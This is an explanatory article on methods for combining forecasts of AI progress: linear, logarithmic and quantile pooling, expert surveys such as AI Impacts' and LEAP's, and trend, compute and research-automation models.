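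For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool is the same as the geometric mean of odds. For a whole distribution, the result depends on whether an event's probability is calculated before or after pooling. Taking the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds that the test is passed after the start of 2035 gives a probability of 0.023%. Pooling their densities first and then calculating the same probability gives 0.13%. The linear pool gives 7.9% in either order.

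One advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it always preserves log-concavity, and *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a proof that no other rule does. A log-concave density, such as that of a normal distribution, has a single peak and a logarithm that never curves upwards. A logarithmic pool of such forecasts therefore also has a single peak, while a linear pool can have several. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a case where the logarithmic pool is exactly right. Suppose two people each test an AI on 20 tasks, and it succeeds on 15 on average. The logarithmic pool of their conclusions is what one person would conclude from 15 successes in 20. Multiplying the densities without taking the root corresponds to 30 successes in 40, which is correct only if the two sets of tasks don't overlap. Taking the root avoids counting shared tasks twice, but it ignores some evidence when no tasks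 are shared.

### Milestones that may never arrive

Quantile averaging can fail for forecasts of dates. If one forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a milestone will never be reached, that forecaster has no 90th percentile to average with the others'. The linear pool still works, because every forecaster can give a probability that the event will have happened by a given date. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the linear pool to forecasts of this kind by averaging these probabilities at each date.

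Quantile averaging also depends on the scale. If one forecaster's median for METR's time horizon is 1 hour and another's is 100 hours, the average is 50.5 hours. But time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so a forecaster might reasonably work with their logarithms, and averaging those and converting back gives 10 hours. One can likewise average dates as calendar years or as the logarithm of the time remaining. The linear and logarithmic pools give the same answer on either scale.

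### Why the linear pool is always at least as wide

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves a general relation between the variances. With equal weights:

variance of linear pool = average variance + variance of the means

variance of linear pool ≥ average variance ≥ variance of quantile average

One can draw a value from the linear pool by picking a forecaster at random and then drawing from that person's distribution. The result varies because each forecaster is uncertain and because the forecasters disagree. In the 2030 and 2034 example, the average variance is 1. The means are each 2 years from their average, so their variance is 4, and the pool's variance is 5. The linear pool's variance equals the average variance only if all the means are the same.

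To draw from the quantile average, one picks a percentile at random and averages every forecaster's value at that percentile. The quantile average's standard deviation therefore can't exceed the average of the forecasters' standard deviations. The square of that average can't exceed the forecasters' average variance, so the quantile average's variance can't either. In Howerton and colleagues' pair of distributions, the quantile average's variance is 56.25, the average variance is 62.5, and the linear pool's variance is 162.5.

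The variance of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters' means are. If the later forecaster's mean moved from 2034 to 2070, quantile averaging would give a normal distribution centred on 2050, still with a standard deviation of one year. Almost all of its probability would fall between 2047 and 2053, a period in which both forecasters give the milestone almost no chance of arriving.

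### A test on 49 expert studies

To check whether this narrowness leads to overconfidence in practice, Cooke then compared the pooled distributions with the known answers to 580 questions. The questions came from 49 studies since 2006, typically about ten from each. In these studies, 530 experts gave percentiles for quantities in their own fields.

The test measures what Cooke calls statistical accuracy. If someone's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The score is the probability that a calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly by chance. On ten questions, for example, a calibrated forecaster would have one true value outside the 90% interval on average, and five or more only about once in 600 tries.

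Cooke compared quantile averaging with two linear pools, one that weighted the experts equally and one that weighted them by their performance on the test questions. Informativeness, a form of sharpness, measures how concentrated each pooled distribution was.

| Rule | Rejected at the 5% level | Rejected at the 0.1% level | Average informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2 of 49 | 1 of 49 | 0.49 |
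| Linear pool, performance weights | 3 of 49 | 1 of 49 | 1.01 |
| Quantile averaging | 28 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 1.03 |

A perfectly calibrated rule would fail about two or three of 49 tests at the 5% level, and the linear pools did about that well. Quantile averaging failed more than half of the tests. In one study of oil, with six experts and 20 questions, the equal-weight linear pool scored 0.88 and quantile averaging scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Cooke checked whether such failures could be predicted before the answers were known, using features such as the number of experts, but found only weak correlations.

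These results are strong evidence that quantile averaging made these experts' forecasts overconfident. They are weaker evidence that the linear pool had the right width, because a short test rarely catches a forecast that is too wide. A calibrated forecaster has a 35% chance of getting all ten true values inside the 90% interval, so a forecaster who does this with absurdly wide intervals doesn't look unusual. The linear pool's low informativeness is a hint that it may have been wider than necessary. (The performance-weighted pool looks better on both counts, but Cooke chose its weights using the same questions.)

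### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

There is also a mathematical argument against the linear pool. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) proves that if the forecasters are calibrated and don't all give the same forecast, their linear pool is too spread out. Hora (2004) had already shown that a linear pool of two different calibrated forecasts can't be calibrated, and the 2013 proof adds the direction of the error.

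The proof uses the percentile at which the outcome falls in each forecast. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles from 0 to 1, which gives those percentiles a variance of 1/12. The linear pool averages the forecasters' cumulative distributions, so the outcome's percentile in the pool is the average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts. The variance of that average is below 1/12 unless the individual percentiles are perfectly correlated. Outcomes therefore fall too close to the middle of the pool, and tail outcomes happen less often than the pool predicts.

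Quantile averaging reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of three independent quantities and some noise. Three forecasters each know one of the quantities and correctly allow for their uncertainty about the rest. On average, their linear pool has a variance of 4.17 and their quantile average has a variance of 3.5, but the squared error of the pooled mean is only 2.83. Someone who knew all three quantities could reduce that error to 1.5. As with averages of single probabilities, neither rule combines the forecasters' separate knowledge.

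The proof assumes calibrated forecasters, but only 26% of Cooke's experts passed the 5% test individually. The linear pool probably did so well in Cooke's data because most of the experts were too confident and the pool's extra width made up for it. Gneiting and Ranjan give the same explanation for the linear pool's success in other fields.

A large disagreement can be a sign of overconfidence. If the forecasters in the 2030 and 2034 example were both calibrated, with independent errors, the gap between their means would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 years, and a gap of four years or more would occur in only about one in 200 questions. Such a gap is a reason to suspect that at least one forecaster's range is too narrow, which favours the linear pool. But close agreement doesn't show that the ranges are wide enough, because the forecasters may all be relying on the same mistaken trend.

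The limited evidence on people forecasting AI progress looks more like overconfidence than excessive caution. Three of the four AI results from the 2022 tournament fell in the tails of the superforecasters' forecasts. All three surprises were in the same direction, though, so widening the forecasts would have helped less than shifting their centres.

Other data favour quantile averaging. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared it with the linear pool on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. When the pool was too narrow, the advantage can't have come from sharpness, which would only make the overconfidence worse, so Lichtendahl and his colleagues attribute it to the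 shape of the distribution. These economists forecast the same statistics every quarter, so they get far more feedback than Cooke's experts or anyone forecasting AGI. Krüger describes the evidence across studies as mixed.

Forecasters can correct the linear pool's width directly if they have enough similar past forecasts, with known outcomes, to set the adjustment. Gneiting and Ranjan discuss a method that squeezes or stretches each forecast around its median by a factor c before averaging. Weather forecasters have used values of c between 0.65 and 1.03. Another method averages the curves first, then passes the result through an adjustable S-shaped function, which can make the pool narrower or wider.

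### Medians, trimming and lone forecasters

One can take the median of the forecasters' values at each percentile instead of the average. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, this gives the same curve as taking the median probability at each value, so combining vertically or horizontally makes no difference. If three forecasters with equal standard deviations centre on 2030, 2034 and 2070, the result is the 2034 forecaster's distribution.

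The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from many research teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, switched from means to medians in July 2020. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain that teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, a spike in Ohio's reported deaths led to forecasts that differed by orders of magnitude. The mean and median performed similarly in most weeks, but the mean sometimes failed badly.

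The median's weakness is that it barely responds to a single outlying forecast, whether that forecast is a software error or the only correct one. In July 2021, only one of the Hub's models predicted rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. But a few weeks later the same model predicted continued growth as the wave receded, and it had the worst score. Ray and colleagues also found that median-based forecasts tended to be lower than mean-based ones, which worsened calibration for cases, where the forecasts were already too low.

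A milder option is to trim some of the probabilities before averaging. Howerton and colleagues describe exterior trimming, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each value and averages the rest. This narrows the linear pool, and it improved the pool's score in 69% of cases in a simulated epidemic with one outlying model. Interior trimming drops the middle probabilities instead, which widens the pool and suits forecasters who agree closely but are overconfident.

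### A different rule for each part of the curve

Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, find that either vertical or horizontal averaging can work better in the tails while the other works better near the centre. They propose radial averaging, which averages the curves along slanted lines that spread out from one or more fixed points. If the lines are horizontal at low percentiles and gradually become vertical at high ones, the pool behaves like a quantile average in its lower tail and like a linear pool in its upper tail.

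For a forecast of AI capabilities, this could keep a minority's expectation of very rapid progress while averaging away small differences at the low end. The result can be narrower than quantile averaging or wider than the linear pool, depending on where the fixed points are. Yu and colleagues choose the points by trying a grid of positions on past forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, which arrived weekly for every state. There is no comparable set of past forecasts for AI milestones, so anyone using the method for them would choose the tails largely by judgment.

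### Rival hypotheses or noise

When there is no track record, Howerton and colleagues suggest choosing a rule based on why the forecasts differ. The linear pool suits forecasts that reflect rival hypotheses, one of which may be right, because it keeps their disagreement as real uncertainty. Quantile averaging is better when every forecaster is making a slightly noisy estimate of the same thing, because it removes disagreement that is mostly noise.

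They tested this with simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models forecast the total number of cases in a year. Two assumed that immunity lasts and two assumed that it wanes, which can lead to a second wave. The linear pool kept a separate hump for that possibility, at 1,500 to 2,000 cases. Quantile averaging moved the hump to between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, an intermediate range that matched neither hypothesis. The linear pool scored better in 84% of simulated outcomes.

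The same models also forecast peak weekly cases, which occur before immunity has time to wane. These forecasts differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. Quantile averaging did better in 54% of outcomes overall, and in 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' estimates. The simulation always drew the truth from within the range the models covered, so it doesn't show how either rule performs when the truth falls outside that range.

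AI forecasts usually contain both kinds of disagreement. Some forecasters expect current trends to continue, and others expect an obstacle such as a shortage of data or power. Within each group, forecasters differ because they fitted slightly different curves. Howerton and colleagues note that such cases may need one rule within groups and another between them. Suppose two forecasters in one group centre on mid-2029 and mid-2030, and two in the other on mid-2033 and mid-2034, all with a standard deviation of one year. Averaging quantiles within each group and then linearly pooling the two results gives a 7.9% chance of a date after the start of 2035. A linear pool of all four forecasts gives 9.4%, and quantile averaging of all four gives 0.13%. The rule used within each group matters little here, but averaging quantiles across the groups almost eliminates the tail.

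## How surveys of AI experts turn many answers into one forecast

Pooling whole distributions requires a full curve from each forecaster, but surveys usually ask for only a few points. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each respondent gives three points for a milestone, each pairing a year with a probability. The organisers fit a curve to each person's points, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

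### From three answers to a pooled curve

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, whose 2,778 respondents had all published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. One of its main questions was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

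Half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half saw three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and gave a probability for each. No respondent switched formats during the survey.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a standard family of curves for waiting times, with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. If t is the number of years after the survey, the density is:

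f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θᵏ)

The denominator makes the total probability 1. The best fit is the curve whose probabilities p̂ᵢ come closest to the respondent's probabilities pᵢ, measured by squared error:

loss = (p₁ − p̂₁)² + (p₂ − p̂₂)² + (p₃ − p̂₃)²

The last step is to average the fitted curves' probabilities at each date (a linear pool), giving equal weight to the two question formats. For high-level machine intelligence, pooling the curves of 1,714 people gave a probability of 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

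### What three points leave open

Three points on a person's probability curve give very little information about its tails. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 53. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these answers almost perfectly. It gives the milestone a 1.0% chance of arriving in the first year and a 0.8% chance of taking more than 100 years.

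But the respondent never said either of those things. They might know of a project that will either succeed within months or fail, and so put most of the first 10% in the first year. They might also think there is a 10% chance that the milestone will never arrive. A gamma curve can't represent that, because it always approaches 100%. The three answers are consistent with anything from 0% to 10% in either tail, and using a gamma curve narrows this to about 1%.

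Sometimes even the 50% date lies outside the range of the answers. The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, in the raw answers from respondents who saw fixed dates, the median probability was 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50.

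For a person who gave those answers, a gamma curve with k = 2 reaches 50% after about 158 years. A lognormal curve (a normal distribution for the logarithm of the waiting time) fits the answers about equally well but reaches 50% after about 229 years. The 71-year difference comes from the choice of curve.

### How wording moves the answer

The pooled 50% date for full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. This gap is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

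Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had been asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or have predicted when employers would adopt the machines.

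The forecast also depends on whether experts are asked for a year or a probability. When experts were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 20 years away. When they were asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only for the date 40 years away. After fitting and pooling, the 50% date was 17 years away when experts gave years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between them.

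Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, as long as the wording stays the same. The pooled date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Even the question format that produced later forecasts in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37 years. Differences in who responds could still affect these comparisons. In 2023, people whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

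Wording also affects forecasts of extreme outcomes. The 2023 survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. Another version asked for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways it could happen, so its probability should be no higher than the overall probability, but the median answer was 10%.

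The pooling rule makes an even larger difference here. The mean answer to the first version was 16.2%, more than three times the median, so such a catastrophe would be a tail outcome for the median forecast but not for the mean. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, with much lower estimates when it included example odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but leaving out such examples doesn't avoid the problem, because respondents must then decide for themselves what a small probability means.

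### Which of the organisers' choices matter

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the result depended on the choice of curve, fitting criterion and pooling rule. Adamczewski also combined the questions about tasks and occupations. The first two rows below use the original method, and the third uses Adamczewski's preferred one.

| Question and method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
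|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method gives 2110 for the occupations question, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

A gamma curve usually can't pass through all three of a person's points, and fitting it by squared error often misses the 10% or 90% point to match the other two more closely. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. Squared error penalizes this no more than changing 50% to 60%. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which sums the log penalty over the three points, using the respondent's probability in place of the outcome.

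Compared with a perfect fit, the log loss rises by 0.02 when the fitted curve gives 60% for a respondent's answer of 50%, and by 0.53 when it gives 99.98% for an answer of 90%. Minimizing squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the respondents Adamczewski examined, but switching to log loss hardly changed the pooled curve.

**The family of curves.** Adamczewski also tried other standard families, such as the Weibull, and "flexible" curves that pass exactly through all three points. They made little difference to the pooled result, which Adamczewski found somewhat surprising. One likely reason is that most of the gamma fits were acceptable. Another is that a linear pool averages probabilities at each date, so even a large change in one person's 50% date may not matter much. The gamma and lognormal curves in the earlier example reach 50% at dates 71 years apart, but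 100 years after the survey they give probabilities of 29% and 24%. The similarity of the pooled results is reassuring about the middle of the pooled curve, but less so about its far tails, where no respondent gave an answer and every curve is an extrapolation.

The choice of pooling rule had a large effect. Adamczewski compared the mean and median of the probabilities at each date, and the median was lower at early dates and higher at late ones. Pooling by the median therefore puts less probability on both very early and very late arrival.

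When asked about full automation of occupations by 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave it a very low probability, and a minority with high probabilities pulled the mean far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. With answers split this way, the median depends on the few people in between and can rise very quickly as they change from "unlikely" to "likely". The resulting steep curve can make a sharply divided group look confident.

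The mean has the opposite problem at late dates, when low curves hold it down. By 2500 most of the fitted curves for full automation of labor are near 100%, but a substantial minority are still low. If a quarter of the curves were still near zero, the mean couldn't rise above about 75%. The date when the mean reaches 80%, 2843, therefore depends heavily on the values of the most sceptical respondents' fitted curves centuries after the last date the survey asked about.

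Averaging years instead of probabilities fails because a few enormous answers determine the result. Among respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of full automation of labor, the median answer was 70 years away, but the mean was about 784,000 years. The geometric mean of odds also fails, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves come extremely close to them.

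Analysts can avoid those zeros by raising every probability below a chosen floor to that floor and lowering every probability above a chosen ceiling to that ceiling. But the choice of floor then largely determines the answer. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. Those limits are strict for a survey that asked half its respondents for the dates at which they would put the probability at 10% and 90%.

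Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, partly because readers tend to remember one number and had mostly picked the earlier one, for tasks. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Pooling makes it harder to choose the more convenient date, but it doesn't explain why respondents answer the two questions so differently.

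Adamczewski's headline forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations. The experts disagreed much more than those two dates suggest. The middle half of their probabilities ran from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The respondents seem not to have known how widely they disagreed. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, and only 10% answered "a lot".

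Earlier charts of the survey made this spread easy to miss. They showed a narrow 95% confidence interval around the mean curve. That interval measures how much the mean curve might change with a different sample of respondents, so it shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as before. The interval that contains 95% of the individual curves covers almost the entire chart.

Adamczewski has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they barely affect the forecast. The choice between the median and the mean affects it most, and it has no clear answer. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement and calls the mean a reasonable option.

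### The survey run in December 2024

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey's fourth round. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, down from 15% in the previous round. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

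| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In just over a year, the forecast date for tasks moved five years earlier and the date for occupations moved 18 years earlier. The gap between them narrowed to 56 years, which is still far too large for two descriptions of nearly the same event.

The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents raise their answers to 10% or more. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

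The researchers who know most about unreleased models are probably underrepresented in the survey. AI Impacts points out that the leading AI companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds its sample. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

### What "the median expert" means

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast METR's time horizons in spring 2026. The institute says it surveys the same panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and accurate forecasters every month, whereas the Expert Survey draws a new sample for each round. Researchers can therefore track how LEAP members' views change and, as questions resolve, how accurate their forecasts were.

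LEAP's results usually describe what "the median expert" expects. This isn't a particular person. For each question, the institute sorts the experts' answers and takes the middle one, which may come from someone different each time. Suppose three experts forecast when a milestone will arrive:

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2027 | 2030 | 2080 |
| Second expert | 2030 | 2040 | 2045 |
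| Third expert | 2035 | 2050 | 2100 |
| "Median expert" | 2030 | 2040 | 2080 |

The median expert's first two dates come from the second expert and the last date from the first, a combination of views that no one on the panel holds. The median answers to different questions can also come from different experts, so they may be hard to reconcile even if each expert's own answers are consistent.

The spread of the experts' medians measures how much the experts disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. If everyone on a panel gave a median of 2040 and an 80% interval from 2030 to 2080, the 25th and 75th percentiles of their medians would both be 2040, even though everyone was very uncertain about the date. The range between those percentiles is therefore neither a confidence interval for the group's median nor a range in which the outcome is likely to fall.

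A pooled distribution includes both the disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. As in the Expert Survey, building one means turning each forecaster's stated percentiles into a full distribution and then averaging the distributions. In LEAP's 2025 report, disagreement between forecasters accounts for 51% of the total variation and their own uncertainty for 49%.

The spread of experts' medians can understate the uncertainty in the pooled forecast. Suppose that the medians follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years, and that each expert's own forecast is also normal. If the 49% and 51% are shares of the variance, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 10/√0.51, or about 14 years.

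| Range | Distance either side of the centre |
|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the group's median | 1.4 years |
| Middle 80% of the experts' medians | 12.8 years |
| Middle 80% of the pooled distribution | 17.9 years |

The pooled distribution gives a probability of only 64% to the range that covers the middle 80% of the medians, and 18% to each tail. Someone who mistook that range for an 80% forecast interval would give each tail only 10%. Even the pooled distribution doesn't account for any error the experts share.

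### A share of panelists or the chance of a scenario

One of LEAP's best-known results came from an easily misreported question about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario a 28% chance.

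A commenter on the announcement objected that this misreported the answers. The question had asked what share of LEAP's panelists would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute then corrected its description, reporting that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can be very different from the probability the expert gives to "rapid" being the most common choice. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", 28% "slow" and 49% "moderate", which leaves no chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that no one will. Both expect a share of 23%, but only the second gives a 23% chance to an outcome that the whole panel would recognise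 as rapid progress. The average answer therefore can't show whether these experts consider rapid progress a tail outcome.

LEAP's question about AGI also relies on the panel's future judgment, but it avoids this problem by asking about a single yes-or-no event, whether most panelists will agree. In spring 2026 the institute also asked the panel for timelines for a rapid-progress scenario.

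## Model-based forecasts and how they are joined to expert judgment

Panels like LEAP collect people's opinions. Models replace some of that judgment with a calculation, so a reader who doubts an assumption can alter it and see how much the forecast changes. But someone still has to choose the model and its inputs and decide how much to trust the result. Forecasters also often rely on the same few data sets and on each other.

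### Extending a trend

The simplest kind of model fits a line to past results and extends it. METR's time horizons, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are a widely used example. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying professionals to do them. It then runs each AI on every task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it an 80% chance of success.

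A forecaster then fits an exponential trend to the horizons of the leading AIs, ordered by release date. If the horizon today is H₀ and it doubles every d months, the forecast for t months from now is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods, using horizons at 50% success. The last column converts each doubling time to yearly growth.

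| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days before it revised and enlarged its set of tasks. The revision lowered the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

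The error bars on a fitted trend reflect noise in the measurements, but not the chance that the trend will bend. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to fit an exponential, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

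Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across the 2-to-30-minute range could therefore overstate how fast AI was improving at the time.

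Even a correct forecast of the time horizon may be of little use for predicting how AI performs on ordinary work. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete there with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

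### Waiting for enough computing power

A compute-based model estimates when someone will be able to afford a training run large enough to produce a given capability. The forecaster needs a probability distribution for the amount of computation required and a projection of the amount available, which depends on spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms. The output is:

P(feasible by year t) = P(computation required ≤ computation available in year t)

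Suppose the median requirement is 10³² operations, with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. The largest affordable run today is equivalent to 10²⁷ operations and grows tenfold every two years. After four years it reaches 10²⁹, one standard deviation below the median, so the probability that it meets the requirement is 16%. After ten years the probability is 50%. If the run grew tenfold every three years instead, the probability would reach 50% five years later.

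The best-known model of this kind comes from AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computation required from comparisons with the human brain. The 2022 tournament asked for some of the same inputs, so Hadshar could put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and keep its distribution for the computation required.

| Enough computation for transformative AI by | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
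|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

Both columns use the same requirement, so the differences come entirely from expectations about the computation available. The 20% for 2050 is close to the 20.5% that the superforecasters gave when asked directly about AGI, although the two milestones aren't identical.

The model includes only computation. Cotra expected its probabilities to be too high in the first few years, because a project that can afford the computation might still lack data or have to wait for testing and regulators. She expected them to be too low in the long run, because researchers might find an entirely different path.

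### Simulating AI that speeds up AI research

A third kind of model accounts for AI's effect on the pace of its own development. The AI Futures Project's model simulates a company's computing power, its human researchers, the share of coding that AI can do and AI's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the simulation, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. The forecasters draw values for the uncertain parameters at random, run the simulation many times and count how many runs reach a milestone by each date.

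That model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces it to eight, which makes the steps easier to follow. Let f be the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the human effort on each one rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when f is 50% and 100 when f is 99%. Research output R then depends on human labor L and computing power C:

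R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Research improves the efficiency of the software, S. The larger β is, the harder each further improvement becomes:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Better software and more computing power then raise f, which starts the next round:

log odds of f = v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)

Here E is the level of C × S at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly further progress turns into automation. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks by 99, which requires C × S to grow about 1,000-fold at the low end and about 240 million-fold at the high end. Kwa estimates that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. At those rates, that growth would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end, before counting any speed-up from the automation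 itself.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. The spread of the simulated dates reflects uncertainty about the parameters, most of which Kwa calls educated guesses, but not the chance that the equations are wrong. Testing the equations on earlier years probably isn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The full model has a similar weakness. Kwa points out that one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast date for the automated coder (the AI a company would keep over its human software engineers) from 2028 to 2049.

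### When two trends disagree

Suppose, as an illustration, that the time horizon is 1.5 hours and two models differ only in its doubling time. A doubling time of seven months gives 1.5 × 2^(12/7), or 4.9 hours, after a year. A doubling time of four months gives 1.5 × 2^(12/4), or 12 hours. There are several ways to average them:

| What one averages | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
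| The two horizons | 8.5 hours | 56 hours |
| Their logarithms | 7.7 hours | 39 hours |
| The two doubling times | 6.8 hours | 31 hours |

Averaging the logarithms is the same as averaging the growth rates, which are 1.7 and 3 doublings a year. A doubling time is the inverse of a growth rate, so averaging the doubling times gives more weight to the slower trend and produces a lower answer.

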